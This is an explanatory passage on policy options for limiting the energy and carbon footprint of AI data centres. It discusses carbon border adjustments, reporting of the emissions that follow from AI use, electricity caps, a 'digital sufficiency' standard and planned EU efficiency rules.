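According to Kunkel and colleagues, carbon prices have so far been too low to change AI companies' behavior, and companies can move computing to places that don't charge for carbon. They propose extending border adjustments, which are charges on imports from countries with weaker carbon pricing, to cover hardware and digital services. They also want companies to report emissions from the use of their AI systems, so an AI company that sells to oil producers would have to count some of the resulting emissions. It would be difficult to divide those emissions between the AI company, the oil company and the motorist.

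A cap limits total electricity use directly. If a government allowed its data centres 50 TWh a year, a more efficient model would let companies do more work within the limit, and rebound could not push consumption above it. But the government would have to decide who gets the electricity, and established companies might secure most of it. Companies could also expand abroad, perhaps on dirtier grids. In the EU, where power stations already have a cap on carbon emissions, a separate limit on data centres might do little for the climate, because other electricity users could use the allowances. It would still save water and ease the strain on local grids.

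*Plateau That Never Comes* supports a stricter principle called digital sufficiency. Anyone who wants more data centres would have to show that the expansion reduces total environmental burdens rather than just moving or postponing them. At present, opponents of a data centre usually have to prove that it will do harm. A company could meet the new standard by closing old server rooms and moving their work to a more efficient building, as many did between 2010 and 2018. A hospital that needed extra computing to read scans would probably fail, since better care does not reduce energy use. A workable version would have to let people weigh such benefits against the environmental harm, which again raises the question of who decides how much computing is enough.

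The European Commission says the EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity, and it plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in 2027. Such standards could rule out the least efficient data centres without limiting how many are built.
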